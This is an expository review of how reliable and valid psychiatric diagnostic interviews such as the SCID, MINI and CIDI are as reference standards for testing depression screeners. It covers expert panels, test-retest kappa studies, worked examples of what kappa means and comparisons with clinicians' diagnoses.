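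Agreement on LEAD diagnoses can be very high within one team. For *Screening efficiency of the Mood and Feelings Questionnaire*, two of the senior authors independently made LEAD diagnoses for 30 randomly chosen patients. They agreed completely on anxiety disorders, behaviour disorders and ADHD, and reached a kappa of 0.92 for depressive disorders. However, both were reading records of the same interviews and visits, so their agreement measures rater variance and does not show whether another interviewer would have recorded different facts.

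The instruction to use all the data is a problem when the data include the test being evaluated. If the experts see a screener's result, it can sway their diagnosis and make the screener look more accurate than it is. In both Swedish questionnaire studies, the experts could read the K-SADS-PL, a semi-structured interview for children, while re-evaluating its diagnoses, so their LEAD labels would probably overstate its accuracy. The labels are a fairer standard for a separate questionnaire, as long as the experts didn't see the answers to it.

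Even if researchers hide the screener's result from the experts, the experts and the screener may still use some of the same evidence. *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses* tested an automated screener that reads what people write about their mental health. The psychotherapists' reports included those written answers along with rating scales, a clinical interview and clinical history. Someone who played down their distress in writing could mislead both the screener and the experts, although the experts' other evidence might have corrected the error.

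### Expert panels and composite standards

Doctors in other fields also have to evaluate tests for conditions that no single measurement can establish. For heart failure, they often use a panel diagnosis, in which a group of experts reviews all the relevant information about each patient and decides the diagnosis. Bertens and colleagues noted in 2013 that panels were becoming more common, although no formal guidance existed on how to run or report them. A panel resembles LEAD but doesn't have to follow the patient over time.

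*The LEADING guideline* (Eijsbroek, Kjell and colleagues, 2025) lists 20 details that researchers should report about a panel, a LEAD procedure or a similar expert diagnosis. The team checked 15 articles from 2022 against the list, and each left out between 18% and 58% of the details. Most didn't report how well the experts agreed. The guideline sets no minimum standard, such as a number of experts, so a study can follow it fully and still have a weak panel. Two members of the team also co-founded a company that builds language-based assessments on expert diagnoses of this kind, which gives them an interest in the method's reputation.

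A panel's consensus label can hide disagreement among its members. If three members think a patient is depressed and two don't, the final label is the same as if all five had agreed. Researchers who keep the individual votes can check whether a screener's apparent errors are mostly in patients the panel disagreed about.

A composite standard combines results by a fixed rule instead of a discussion. To diagnose an infection, for example, researchers may combine a culture, which grows the organism, with a PCR test, which detects its genetic material. They decide in advance whether a patient needs one positive result or two. A psychiatric version could combine a SCID with a relative's account. Accepting either one would catch more people who hide symptoms from the interviewer, but it would also label more healthy people as ill. Requiring both would mislabel fewer healthy people but miss more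 people who are ill.

Anyone who applies such a rule to the same results will get the same answer, which a panel can't guarantee. But the rule can't account for circumstances, such as a relative not having seen the patient for a year. Combining tests also helps less when they tend to be wrong about the same patients. An interview and a questionnaire both depend on what the patient is willing to disclose, so adding the questionnaire would do little to identify a patient who conceals everything.

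### What set questions can miss

In *The psychiatric interview*, Julie Nordgaard, Louis Sass and Josef Parnas object to the way structured interviews collect evidence. They argue that such interviews treat a symptom as already fully formed in the patient's mind, so that the right question will bring it out. In their view, many symptoms have no such definite form. A person may never have put the experience into words, and its meaning depends on the experiences around it. Someone who says "I feel depressed" may mean low mood, anger, fatigue, a loss of meaning or a sense of being unreal.

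Nordgaard and colleagues' main example is a 27-year-old man who isolated himself and spent his time painting. In a structured interview, he reported low mood, loss of interest, insomnia, tiredness, poor concentration and thoughts of death, and he denied having delusions, which led to a diagnosis of major depression. In a conversational interview on another occasion, he explained that he was awake at night because he slept during the day, and that he concentrated well on his art and on computer games. Along with suicidal thoughts, he had thoughts of strangling a dog or stabbing his mother "just to see what would happen", and these felt alien to him. He said it was "very strange to look out through these two eyes", and he often looked in the mirror to check that he existed. Nordgaard and colleagues thought this suggested a schizophrenia spectrum disorder.

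If the first interview had supplied the reference label, a depression screener that flagged this man would have earned a true positive.

The paper also reproduces parts of two interviews with one patient. In the structured interview, he said no when asked whether thoughts that were not his own had ever been put into his head. In the conversational one, he first described thoughts that ran out of control. When the interviewer asked whether they ever felt alien, he replied that some "solemn" thoughts seemed to have been sent from elsewhere, and then said that they came from God. Nordgaard and colleagues suggest that he hadn't recognised his experience in the structured interview's blunt question, or that it became clear to him only as he talked.

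They don't want to go back to ordinary unstructured diagnosis, which they consider notoriously unreliable. Their interviewer must learn enough to score every item on a list afterwards, but the questions follow the patient's story. A yes or no is never enough without an example in the patient's own words. They report that experienced clinicians with suitable training can reach excellent agreement this way.

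Defenders of the SCID can reply that much of this criticism applies to fully structured interviews. Nordgaard and colleagues treat the SCID as fully structured, but Segal and colleagues point out that its interviewers may rephrase a question, challenge an answer and ask for clarification. First and colleagues also tell interviewers not to accept a bare "yes". These rules protect better against a mistaken yes than a mistaken no, because a plain no may give the interviewer nothing to follow up unless the person's behaviour or record raises suspicion.

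Interviewers are allowed to probe, but *Is it in your basic personality?*, a study of diagnostic interviews for personality disorders, describes the SCID's version for those disorders as strongly directing the conversation. Interviewers still influence the outcome through how they respond to an answer and what they ask next. The flexibility that helps them uncover a symptom can therefore also lead two interviewers to different diagnoses.

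The two examples can't show how often set questions fail, because the authors chose them to illustrate the argument. The conversational interview may also have been wrong. Its interviewer was the first to suggest that the patient's thoughts might feel alien, which a sceptic could call a leading question, although the patient then explained in his own words where they came from. *Does method matter?* tested the wider claim on 55 patients at a unit for psychotic disorders, where subtle symptoms of the kind Nordgaard and colleagues describe are likely to matter most. It found poor agreement for diagnoses from structured interviews, but the problem may not be equally common among people who take a depression screener at a family doctor's surgery.

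The richer interview also takes a long time. In *Exploring schizophrenia spectrum psychopathology in borderline personality disorder*, which Parnas co-wrote, interviews that included a detailed life history and several symptom scales lasted five hours on average, usually spread over two or three sessions.

### Severity scores instead of diagnoses

Some of the interview's instability comes from turning its ratings into a yes-or-no diagnosis. Suppose an interviewer gives a patient a 3 for five symptoms of depression and a 1 for the other four. If a second interviewer rates one of those five symptoms a 2, the patient no longer has the diagnosis. If the researchers had added up the nine ratings instead, the total would have fallen only from 19 to 18, on a scale from 9 to 27.

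Shankman and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability and validity of severity dimensions of psychopathology*, tested this alternative on 234 people from clinics and the wider community. They used an adapted SCID to build severity scales for ten kinds of disorder, including depression, PTSD, panic disorder and alcohol problems, with separate scales for current and lifetime symptoms. They interviewed some participants again to measure test-retest reliability, and assessed some a year later to see how well the first interview predicted their symptoms and daily functioning.

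Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely a scale's items vary together, was above 0.80 for every severity scale. The scores were also reliable on retest and predicted how people were doing a year later better than the diagnoses alone did. Shankman and colleagues concluded that the severity scales were far superior to the diagnoses on these measures.

Some advantage was to be expected, because a yes-or-no diagnosis discards most of what the interviewer recorded. Someone with nine severe symptoms will probably be doing worse in a year than someone with five mild ones, though both have the same diagnosis. The results show that the SCID collects useful information beyond the diagnosis, but not that its ratings are correct. If a patient conceals a symptom, or an interviewer mistakes ordinary regret for excessive guilt, the error enters the score as well as the diagnosis.

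Personality disorders show a similar pattern. *Reliability and validity of the German version of the Structured Interview* cites kappas of 0.48 to 0.98 for agreement between SCID raters on the diagnoses, and intraclass correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 for agreement on severity ratings. Intraclass correlations measure agreement on numerical scores, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

Researchers can collect both a diagnosis and a severity rating. According to Columbia Psychiatry's *Structured Clinical Interview for DSM Disorders (SCID)*, they may add severity scales of their choice to the research version of the interview. LeBeau, Bögels and colleagues (2015) note in *Integrating dimensional assessment and categorical diagnosis in DSM-5* that the American Psychiatric Association has strongly encouraged severity ratings since DSM-5, but as a supplement to diagnosis.

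A clinic needs a yes-or-no answer because it has to decide whom to refer. If it refers everyone who scores 19 or more, a one-point disagreement matters again for people near the cut-off. Supporters of severity scores can answer that the clinic may choose a cut-off to suit its purpose. They can add that the scores let researchers distinguish a near miss, such as a false alarm about someone with four symptoms, from a more serious error, such as a false alarm about someone with none, which suggests that the screener has picked up something else.

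Like a PHQ-9 total, a sum of symptom ratings omits the other diagnostic criteria, so someone still has to check for other causes and past mania before the score can guide treatment.

### What would decide between the three views

Researchers can test many of the claims on which these critics disagree with one another and with the interview's defenders. If a second interviewer nearly always reaches the same diagnosis, there is little random error to correct, and severity scores lose part of their appeal. But both interviewers could be wrong, so the case for LEAD or a conversational interview depends on whether single interviews often miss what a fuller assessment finds, and whether the fuller assessment is right.

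Missing data affect every proposal that uses the individual ratings. Skip rules save time when only the diagnosis matters, but they leave blanks in a severity score, and researchers have to decide how to interpret them. It is still unclear how much errors in the labels change a screener's measured accuracy. An ordinary interview is probably good enough if a realistic error rate moves sensitivity by one or two percentage points, but if the change is 20 points, researchers will have to correct their figures or pay for a better standard.

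## Whether a second interview gives the same diagnosis

Researchers check an interview's consistency in two ways. In a joint-interview study, two raters judge the same conversation, either in the room or from a recording. In a test-retest study, a second interviewer sees the person again, usually within two weeks and without knowing the first result. The two methods can give very different results. Shabani, Masoumian and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of Structured Clinical Interview for DSM‐5 Disorders*, used both methods with patients at three psychiatric centres in Tehran. Two raters of the same SCID-5 interview agreed almost perfectly about depressive disorders, with a coefficient of 0.95. When patients had another interview seven to ten days later, the coefficient was 0.40.

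Researchers testing a screener usually interview each person once and use the result as the reference label. Readers need test-retest studies to know whether another interviewer, on another day, would have given the same label.

### Why joint interviews agree more than repeated ones

Two raters of one interview can differ only in how they score it. In a second interview, the interviewer may ask different follow-up questions, and the person may disclose something they had withheld or remember the dates of an old episode differently. Their condition may also have changed. Even a small change can matter, because a current SCID diagnosis of depression covers the past month, and holding the second interview nine days later moves that period forward by nine days.

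Joint interviews can also exaggerate agreement by revealing the first rater's decision. If the interviewer leaves the depression module after two questions, anyone listening knows the interviewer has ruled out a current episode. Segal and colleagues praise a study by Riskind and colleagues for removing this clue by having interviewers complete the full sections on major depression and generalised anxiety with 75 outpatients, whatever the first answers were. Kappa between the interviewers and the raters who watched the videotapes was 0.72 for depression and 0.79 for generalised anxiety. A Norwegian study of 54 audiotaped interviews found kappas of 0.93 and 0.95 for the same two diagnoses. In the largest test-retest study of the early SCID, they were 0.64 and 0.56.

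### What interviewers disagree about

Brown, Di Nardo and colleagues (2001), in *Reliability of DSM-IV Anxiety and Mood Disorders*, recorded the main reason for each disagreement between interviewers. They had 362 outpatients at a US anxiety centre interviewed twice, on average 11 days apart, using the Anxiety Disorders Interview Schedule (ADIS), which is semi-structured like the SCID but focuses on anxiety and mood disorders. After both interviewers had recorded their diagnoses, the staff discussed the case, and one of two senior researchers classified the reason for any disagreement.

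At least one interviewer diagnosed current major depression in 111 patients. Both did so in 58 of them, and only one did in the other 53, who made up 15% of the whole sample. Kappa was 0.59. The researchers attributed only nine of the disagreements to a clear change in the patient's condition. Counting those nine as agreements would raise kappa to about 0.66, so real change explains a small part of the disagreement. It may explain more in other studies, because Brown and colleagues accepted patients on antidepressants only if their dose had been stable for at least three months.

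For most disorders, the most common reason for disagreement was that the patient had told the two interviewers different things. This accounted for 55% of the disagreements about generalised anxiety and all of those about PTSD. A better follow-up question can also produce a different answer, so these differences don't necessarily mean the patients were unreliable. By contrast, in about two-thirds of the disagreements about phobias and OCD, both interviewers noted the symptoms, but only one thought they caused enough distress or interference for a diagnosis.

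When the interviewers disagreed about major depression, the second often chose a related diagnosis. In 15 cases this was a residual category for depression that doesn't meet the full criteria for any specific disorder, and in 12 it was dysthymia, a milder but longer-lasting depression. In only three was it an anxiety disorder. Both interviewers therefore considered many of these patients depressed, but a study that records only major depression would mark it as present after one interview and absent after the other.

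Interviewers sometimes agreed more closely on the ratings behind a diagnosis than on the diagnosis. For dysthymia, the two interviewers' ratings of the key symptoms correlated at 0.78, while kappa for the diagnosis was only 0.31. This supports researchers who prefer severity scores to diagnoses. However, ratings of the overall severity of dysthymia correlated at only 0.36, so replacing a diagnosis with a score does not always improve agreement.

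### The 2026 meta-analysis

In May 2026, Weiyi Xie of McMaster University and colleagues published a review of test-retest studies in *JAMA Network Open*. They found 57 studies of standardised diagnostic interviews with adults and combined 46 of them, with 8,146 participants. HealthDay's *Diagnostic Interviews May Not Be Reliable for Behavioral Health Diagnoses* (2026) reports a pooled kappa of 0.69. Kappa was 0.72 for substance use disorders and 0.65 for mental disorders. *Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews in Behavioural Health*, a blog post by NovoPsych, which sells assessment software, gives a range of 0.55 to 0.74 for individual mental disorders, with depressive and anxiety disorders at about 0.63 to 0.64.

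Julie Nordgaard, the critic of structured interviews whose case of the young painter appeared earlier, co-wrote the review. But its result is close to the kappa of 0.61 that the SCID's own developers found for current disorders among patients in 1992.

The results varied far more than chance would explain. I², the share of the variation between results that reflects real differences rather than sampling error, was 93%. The pooled figure is an average over many different situations, so a new study's result could easily be well above or below it. The kind of disorder explains some of the variation, as the gap between substance use and mental disorders shows. Xie and colleagues also tested whether characteristics of the studies explained it, and several did not. Individual studies suggest possible causes, including how common the disorder was and how the interviewers worked.

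Gizmodo's *Gold Standard for Mental Health Diagnosis May Leave Patients Miscategorized, Study Finds* quotes the review's conclusion that repeating a typical interview would mean "reversing initial diagnostic findings for a substantial proportion of patients". The size of that proportion depends on who is counted.

### What a kappa of 0.65 means for one person

Suppose that researchers interview 1,000 people twice, that each interview diagnoses depression in 15% of them, and that kappa is 0.65. If the two interviews were unrelated, someone with a first diagnosis would have a 15% chance of a second. If they always agreed, the chance would be 100%. Kappa gives the distance covered between those two points:

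0.15 + 0.65 × 0.85 = 0.70

| | Second interview: present | Second interview: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interview: present | 105 | 45 | 150 |
| First interview: absent | 45 | 805 | 850 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 150 people diagnosed at the first interview, 45 are not diagnosed at the second. Another 45 are diagnosed only at the second, so 90 people, or 9% of the whole group, change status. The two interviews agree on the other 91%, most of whom receive no diagnosis either time. People diagnosed at the first interview have a 70% chance of the same result at the second, compared with 95% for people who were not.

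At this prevalence, the review's range for individual mental disorders gives a 62% to 78% chance that a second interview will repeat a diagnosis. This assumes that both interviews diagnose the same number of people.

Brown and colleagues' results for depression show that the example is realistic. Averaged over the two interviews, 23% of their patients received the diagnosis, and kappa was 0.59. The formula gives a 69% chance that a diagnosis made in one interview would also be made in the other, which matches the patient counts.

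### Patients and non-patients

The SCID's developers, Williams and colleagues, ran the 1992 study at six sites in the United States and one in Germany. Their 25 interviewers, all mental health professionals, worked in randomly matched pairs, and both members of a pair interviewed the same person within two weeks. The study used the DSM-III-R version and included 390 patients and 202 non-patients. The non-patients matter more for many screeners, which are meant to find depression in people who aren't already in psychiatric care.

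Agreement was much worse among non-patients than among patients. Averaged over all disorders, kappa for current diagnoses was 0.61 among patients and 0.37 among non-patients. For lifetime diagnoses, it was 0.68 and 0.51. For current major depression, it was 0.64 and 0.42. Among patients, kappa ranged from 0.40 for dysthymia to 0.86 for bulimia.

Williams and colleagues thought the study might have underrated the SCID, partly because they were still revising the interview during the first six months. Segal and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that a finished version would have done better. The kappa for depression among non-patients is also imprecise. Interviewers diagnosed depression in only 4% of that group, or roughly 16 times in 404 interviews, so a few different decisions would have changed the kappa considerably.

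The low prevalence alone could explain most of the fall. Suppose that each interview detects 80% of depressed people and wrongly diagnoses depression in 2% of everyone else, and that the errors in the two interviews are unrelated. The table applies these invented error rates to 1,000 patients and 1,000 non-patients. The number of depressed people in each group is chosen so that interviewers diagnose 31% of patients and 4% of non-patients, as they did in 1992.

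| | Patients | Non-patients |
|---|---|---|
| Actually depressed | 372 | 26 |
| Diagnosed at the first interview | 310 | 40 |
| Of these, actually depressed | 297 | 21 |
| Diagnosed again at the second interview | 238 | 17 |
| Chance that a diagnosis is repeated | 77% | 42% |
| Kappa | 0.66 | 0.40 |

The interviews are equally accurate in both groups, yet kappa falls from 0.66 to 0.40, almost exactly as it did in the real study. So few non-patients are depressed that nearly half of all diagnoses in that group are false, and almost all of these false diagnoses are not repeated at the second interview. Real interviewers may also have found non-patients harder to judge, since mild symptoms are more likely to fall near the threshold for diagnosis. The published kappas can't separate the two explanations.

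A group can have a lower kappa even when fewer of its members change status. On the 1992 figures for depression, about 15% of patients would have changed status between interviews, compared with 4% to 5% of non-patients. Kappa is lower for non-patients because the changes are concentrated among the few who have a diagnosis. Those people supply the positive labels in a screener study, and on these figures fewer than half of them would have the same label after another interview.

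Researchers could repeat the interview only for people whom the first one diagnosed. In the invented example, this would require just 40 extra interviews per 1,000 non-patients and would remove nearly all the false diagnoses. It would also rule out four of the 21 people who really were depressed, and it would not find the five whom the first interview missed.

### Later versions of the SCID

A study of the Persian translation of the DSM-IV version gave similar results. As Shabani and colleagues report, Sharifi and colleagues recruited 299 patients in Tehran and interviewed 104 of them twice, three to seven days apart. Kappa exceeded 0.6 for most diagnoses, but the overall figure was 0.52 for current disorders and 0.55 for lifetime ones. A lifetime diagnosis can change between interviews even though a past episode can't disappear in a week, because the person has to remember the episode, describe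 it in the same way and place its symptoms in the same two-week period.

The two larger studies of the SCID-5 both used the clinician version. In Brazil, Osório and colleagues had 12 psychiatrists and psychologists take turns as interviewer and observer with 180 participants. Kappa in joint interviews was above 0.70 for most diagnoses. Agreement between separate interviews was lower, though the team considered it adequate. They also compared telephone and face-to-face interviews and judged the telephone version suitable, which could make repeat interviews cheaper. They warned that professionals with little psychiatric experience should use the instrument carefully.

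*Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder*, a Japanese study that used the SCID-5, appears to be summarizing the Brazilian results when it gives test-retest kappas of 0.75 or more for major depression, bipolar disorder and psychotic disorders. These would be among the highest kappas for any version of the SCID.

The Iranian study found much less agreement on retest. Five doctoral students in clinical psychology conducted the interviews. The coefficients ranged from 0.90 to 1.00 in joint interviews, but on retest they ranged from 0.40 for depressive disorders to 0.77 for OCD, with substance use disorders at 0.41 and psychotic disorders at 0.51. Shabani and colleagues call the retest reliability good for everything except depression, which is too favorable a rating for substance use disorders. They also give the number of people interviewed twice as 106 in one place and 113 in another.

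These coefficients are phi, a correlation between two yes-or-no results, rather than kappa. Phi equals kappa when both interviews diagnose the same proportion of people, and a positive phi is higher than kappa when the proportions differ, so kappa for depressive disorders was at most 0.40. Low prevalence can't explain a kappa this low, because the hospitals' psychiatrists had diagnosed a depressive disorder in 47% of the full sample. At that prevalence, a kappa of 0.40 means that about three in ten patients would gain or lose the diagnosis at the second interview.

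Some patients may have improved between interviews, since the sample included inpatients in their first week in hospital, when treatment was presumably just beginning. But schizophrenia and substance use disorders rarely go away in ten days, and agreement on those was poor too. The students' limited experience is another possible reason, in line with the Brazilian warning. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but they show that a team can't infer good retest reliability from another team's good results with the same interview, or from its own raters' agreement about recordings.

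### A fully structured interview

A fully structured interview should be more reliable if differences in questioning were the main problem. Hoyer, Voss and colleagues (2020), in *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, tested one at a university in Dresden. The DIA-X-5 is a German descendant of the CIDI, updated for DSM-5. Sixty people, mostly young and well educated, had two interviews with different interviewers, an average of nine days apart.

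For lifetime major depression, 17 people received the diagnosis in both interviews, 37 in neither, and six in only one. Kappa was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.95). It was 0.71 for generalised anxiety disorder and 0.90 for PTSD, although only six people had PTSD in either interview.

Agreement was much lower for social anxiety disorder, with a kappa of 0.29. Sixteen people received the diagnosis at least once, but only four received it both times. The 12 whose diagnosis changed all answered yes to the opening question about social fears in both interviews. Nine of them differed between interviews on a single criterion, most often because they gave different answers about how long the anxiety had lasted or whether they avoided the situations they feared. Fixed questions can't prevent such changes when a diagnosis requires meeting every criterion on a long list.

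For most disorders, the first interview produced more diagnoses than the second. After two hours of questions, some people may have learned that each yes leads to more questions, and so answer yes less often the second time. Others may remember their first answers and repeat them, which would make the interview look more reliable than it is. Hoyer and colleagues told participants to disregard their earlier answers, but nobody can check whether they did.

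Hoyer and colleagues' results for depression and generalised anxiety are better than those of the SCID's 1992 study, but the two are only roughly comparable. Hoyer and colleagues had a small sample in which a third of people had a lifetime diagnosis of depression, whereas the 1992 figures are for current disorders. Reliability also varies between places that use the same structured questions. *Validity and reliability of the Mini International Neuropsychiatric Interview in Sub-Saharan Africa* found a retest kappa of 0.78 for its broad group of psychosis cases, but reliability ranged from good to poor across countries.

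### The low figures from the DSM-5 field trials

Much lower figures come from the trials that the American Psychiatric Association ran before it published DSM-5. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) gives a kappa of 0.28 for major depression, both in adults and in children and adolescents. For generalised anxiety disorder, which only one site tested successfully, the kappa was 0.20. Boberg and colleagues cite the trials as evidence that psychiatric diagnosis has not become more reliable.

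These figures come from clinicians' usual interviews, not from the SCID. Two clinicians saw each patient on separate occasions, and each then used a computerised checklist to record which criteria supported the diagnosis. They had the DSM-5 criteria but no set questions, and they didn't have to examine every relevant disorder before reaching a conclusion.

The trial team explained the low figures by noting that many patients had several disorders at once. One clinician might find that a patient meets full criteria for PTSD, depression, generalised anxiety and alcohol use disorder, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD. They would agree only about PTSD. The results from Houston fit this pattern, with a kappa of 0.69 for PTSD and 0.25 for depression. Two SCID interviewers could still disagree about such a patient, but both would have asked about depression.

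Brown and colleagues' results can be roughly compared with those of the field trials, because the criteria for depression were essentially the same in DSM-IV and DSM-5. Their semi-structured interview gave a kappa of 0.59 for depression and 0.65 for generalised anxiety. Some of the difference must come from the patients, because the field trials accepted people with unclear or overlapping problems, whereas Brown and colleagues excluded those with current psychosis, recent substance abuse or an urgent risk of suicide. Their interviewers had also passed a demanding certification.

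Ordinary interviews sometimes produce good agreement. In the field trials, kappa was 0.67 for PTSD and 0.78 for major neurocognitive disorder, the DSM-5 term for dementia. The DSM-III trials also used ordinary interviews and had an overall kappa of 0.72, although a third of their patients had joint interviews. The field trials are therefore a reason to be cautious about depression labels taken from routine practice, but they can't show how much of the problem a structured interview would solve.

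The standard for an acceptable kappa had also changed. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, a letter by Robert Spitzer, Janet Williams and colleagues, says that the DSM-III trials counted only values above 0.7 as good agreement. It objects to a commentary by Kraemer and colleagues, who considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal for DSM-5 and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable. The kappa of 0.64 for depression among patients in the 1992 SCID study is "fair" on Segal and colleagues' scale but "very good" by the standard of the DSM-5 field trials. Researchers can avoid this argument by reporting the probability that a second interview repeats the diagnosis, as long as they also report the prevalence.

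### Agreement and accuracy

Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the US–UK project illustrated. The field trial report gives the example of fever, which doctors can detect reliably even though it doesn't identify any one disease.

Training can improve reliability without improving accuracy. Brown and colleagues certified trainees only after they had matched a senior interviewer's diagnoses in three of five consecutive interviews, without any procedural errors. This ensures that trainees apply the rules as the senior staff do. If the senior staff had an odd idea of what counts as excessive worry, the trainees would learn it too, and kappa would rise.

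Fixed wording carries a similar risk. A person who misunderstands a question in the DIA-X-5 will probably misunderstand it again nine days later, because the second interviewer reads the same words. A SCID interviewer who asks for an example might notice the misunderstanding. If only the second interviewer notices it, that could correct the diagnosis but lower the interview's retest reliability.

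Disagreement between the two interviews sets a minimum for errors. If they conflict and the person hasn't changed, exactly one of the two labels is wrong. In the example with 1,000 people and a kappa of 0.65, the two rounds of interviews produce 2,000 labels and 90 conflicts, so at least 4.5% of the labels are wrong. If real change caused 17% of the conflicts, as it did for depression in Brown and colleagues' study, the minimum is 3.7%. Repeated interviews give no useful maximum, because anyone both interviewers misjudged is among the 910 people they agreed on.

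## How often the interview is wrong, and whether interviews agree

To count an interview's errors, researchers need a second diagnosis that they trust more than the interview's. Every published error rate depends on that second diagnosis, because its mistakes can be counted as the interview's. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people are depressed and that a SCID interviewer labels all 1,000 correctly. Researchers then compare those labels with the diagnoses of an expert panel, which is right about 90% of the depressed people and 90% of the others. The panel diagnoses depression in 180 people who have it and 80 who don't. The SCID interviewer diagnosed only 180 of those 260 people with depression, so the study reports a sensitivity of 69% when the true figure is 100%.

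A comparison can also flatter the interview, as probably happened in the Swedish studies whose experts could read the interviews they were re-evaluating.

### Comparisons with clinicians' diagnoses

In Brazil, Osório and colleagues compared diagnoses from the clinician version of the SCID-5 with LEAD diagnoses, which experts make from all the evidence about a person over time. Positive agreement ranged from 73% to 97%, and sensitivity and specificity were above 70%. They concluded that the interview is valid for everyday clinical use. A specificity of 70% would be poor for a reference standard, because if 100 of 1,000 people had a disorder, the interview would wrongly diagnose it in 270 of the other 900. But Osório and colleagues describe the specificity as high, so it was presumably well above 70% for most disorders.

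In an Iranian study of 245 patients, Shabani and colleagues compared SCID-5 diagnoses with those in the hospitals' files, and they give figures for each group of disorders. For the hospital diagnosis, a trainee psychiatrist interviewed the patient, and staff collected the patient's history and spoke to relatives where they could. A supervising psychiatrist then interviewed the patient independently and made the final decision. The doctoral students who conducted the SCID interviews didn't know the hospital diagnosis. That diagnosis drew on more evidence than a single interview, but unlike LEAD it did not require months of follow-up.

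| Disorder group | Patients with the hospital diagnosis | SCID sensitivity | SCID specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia and other psychotic disorders | 46 | 89% | 98% |
| Bipolar disorders | 22 | 82% | 96% |
| Depressive disorders | 116 | 84% | 84% |
| Substance use disorders | 25 | 88% | 96% |
| Anxiety disorders | 19 | 94% | 78% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 34 | 82% | 96% |

For depressive disorders, these percentages mean that the SCID missed about 19 of the 116 patients and diagnosed about 21 of the other 129. The SCID and hospital diagnoses therefore differed for about 16% of patients. This helps explain the poor agreement between repeated interviews in the same study. If two interviews each had a sensitivity and specificity of 84%, and their errors were unrelated, the coefficient between them would be about 0.46, compared with the 0.40 that the study found.

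The result for anxiety disorders is harder to interpret. The SCID found 18 of the 19 patients whom the psychiatrists had diagnosed, but it also diagnosed an anxiety disorder in about 50 others. Shabani and colleagues conclude that clinicians should be cautious about using the interview for anxiety. But the hospital files may have been incomplete. The psychiatrists made only 262 diagnoses in these six groups for 245 patients, little more than one each. A doctor who admits someone with severe depression may not record a phobia, whereas a SCID interviewer asks about anxiety disorders whatever else the person has. Some of the 50 apparent false positives were probably real but unrecorded cases.

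### Patients with psychosis

Two Scandinavian studies found much worse results among patients in hospital for the first time. The first was a Danish study led by Nordgaard, *Assessing the diagnostic validity of a structured psychiatric interview* (2012). A trained interviewer who was not a clinician gave the DSM-IV version of the SCID to 100 newly admitted patients with a variety of disorders. Two experienced research clinicians then agreed on a lifetime diagnosis for each patient, using several sources, including a long videotaped interview. The SCID diagnosed schizophrenia in only 19% of the patients whom the clinicians diagnosed with it, and in none of the others.

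*Does method matter?* repeated the comparison with 55 patients at a Norwegian unit for psychosis. A social worker who had done two supervised practice interviews conducted the SCID. A team of psychiatrists and psychologists made the consensus diagnosis from conversational interviews, medical records, relatives' accounts and medical tests. The main diagnosis from the SCID differed from the team's for about three in five patients.

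| Study | SCID interviewer | Compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shabani and colleagues | Doctoral students in psychology | Supervising psychiatrist | 89% | 98% |
| *Does method matter?* | Trained social worker | Hospital team's consensus | 46% | 95% |
| *Assessing the diagnostic validity of a structured psychiatric interview* | Trained non-clinician | Two research clinicians' consensus | 19% | 100% |

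(The Iranian figures cover all psychotic disorders and the Scandinavian ones schizophrenia alone.)

Of the 35 Norwegian patients with a consensus diagnosis of schizophrenia, the SCID missed 19. Of those 19, seven received no firm diagnosis from the interview, four received a diagnosis of a substance use disorder, three a different psychotic disorder, three a mood disorder and two an anxiety disorder. The researchers suspect that many patients hid their psychotic experiences and that the SCID relies too heavily on self-report. They cite a study by Fennig and colleagues in which 13.7% of first-admission patients with psychosis denied all their psychotic symptoms and another 33.3% revealed only some of them.

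Errors about schizophrenia can also produce wrong labels for depression. Nine of the Norwegian patients had a main diagnosis of major depression on the SCID, and the consensus team agreed about only one of them. The team diagnosed seven of the others with schizophrenia, another psychotic disorder or schizotypal disorder, and one with bipolar disorder. Some of these eight may still have been depressed. The study ranked diagnoses and kept only the highest for each patient, so the comparison would leave out a depressive episode if the patient also had schizotypal disorder.

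One objection is that these studies tested an unusually weak form of the SCID. The Norwegian social worker had no training in psychopathology and conducted the interview "in a fully structured way", while the SCID's developers want interviewers to use clinical judgement and evidence from records and staff. *Does method matter?* itself describes studies with much better agreement, and in several of them the SCID interviewers had also read the medical records. In one, by Basco and colleagues, psychiatric nurses' SCID diagnoses improved significantly when they included the records.

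The consensus diagnoses may also be wrong. If the experts diagnosed schizophrenia too readily, even an accurate interview would appear to have low sensitivity and near-perfect specificity. Nordgaard and the Norwegian team both favour interviews that look for subtle disturbances in a person's sense of self, and clinicians who look for such signs will probably find more of them. But this probably doesn't explain most of the missed cases, since many patients clearly told the SCID interviewer less than they told the hospital staff.

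Few people in a family doctor's waiting room have schizophrenia, so this error would affect few depression labels there. It is a greater concern when researchers test a depression screener on psychiatric wards, and they should give their SCID interviewers the patients' records.

### The same symptoms under three interviews

Many studies of screeners use the MINI or the CIDI instead of the SCID, and reviewers usually combine the results as if all three interviews gave the same diagnoses. The simplest way to check would be to give the same people two interviews, but until recently no study that did so had more than 61 cases of depression. The Depression Screening Data (DEPRESSD) Collaboration instead collects the original records from studies in which people completed a depression questionnaire and had a diagnostic interview within two weeks of each other. It then tests whether people with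 the same questionnaire score are more likely to receive a diagnosis from one interview than from another.

The largest of these analyses is by Wu, Levis and colleagues, in *Probability of Major Depression Classification Based on the SCID, CIDI and MINI*. It covers 69,405 participants in 212 studies, of whom 7,574 had major depression. The studies had used one of three questionnaires, the PHQ-9, the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale or the depression part of the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale. The team converted every score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average for its questionnaire, so that the three could be compared. For each questionnaire, they then fitted a model of this form:

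log odds of a diagnosis = study effect + a × interview + b × score + other characteristics

The odds of a diagnosis are the number of people who receive it divided by the number who don't. "Interview" is 0 for the SCID and 1 for the alternative, so eᵃ is the odds ratio, the factor by which the alternative interview multiplies the odds for people with the same score. The other characteristics include age and the country's level of development. A second model adds the term c × interview × score, so the odds ratio can change with symptom severity. The team then pooled the results from the three questionnaires.

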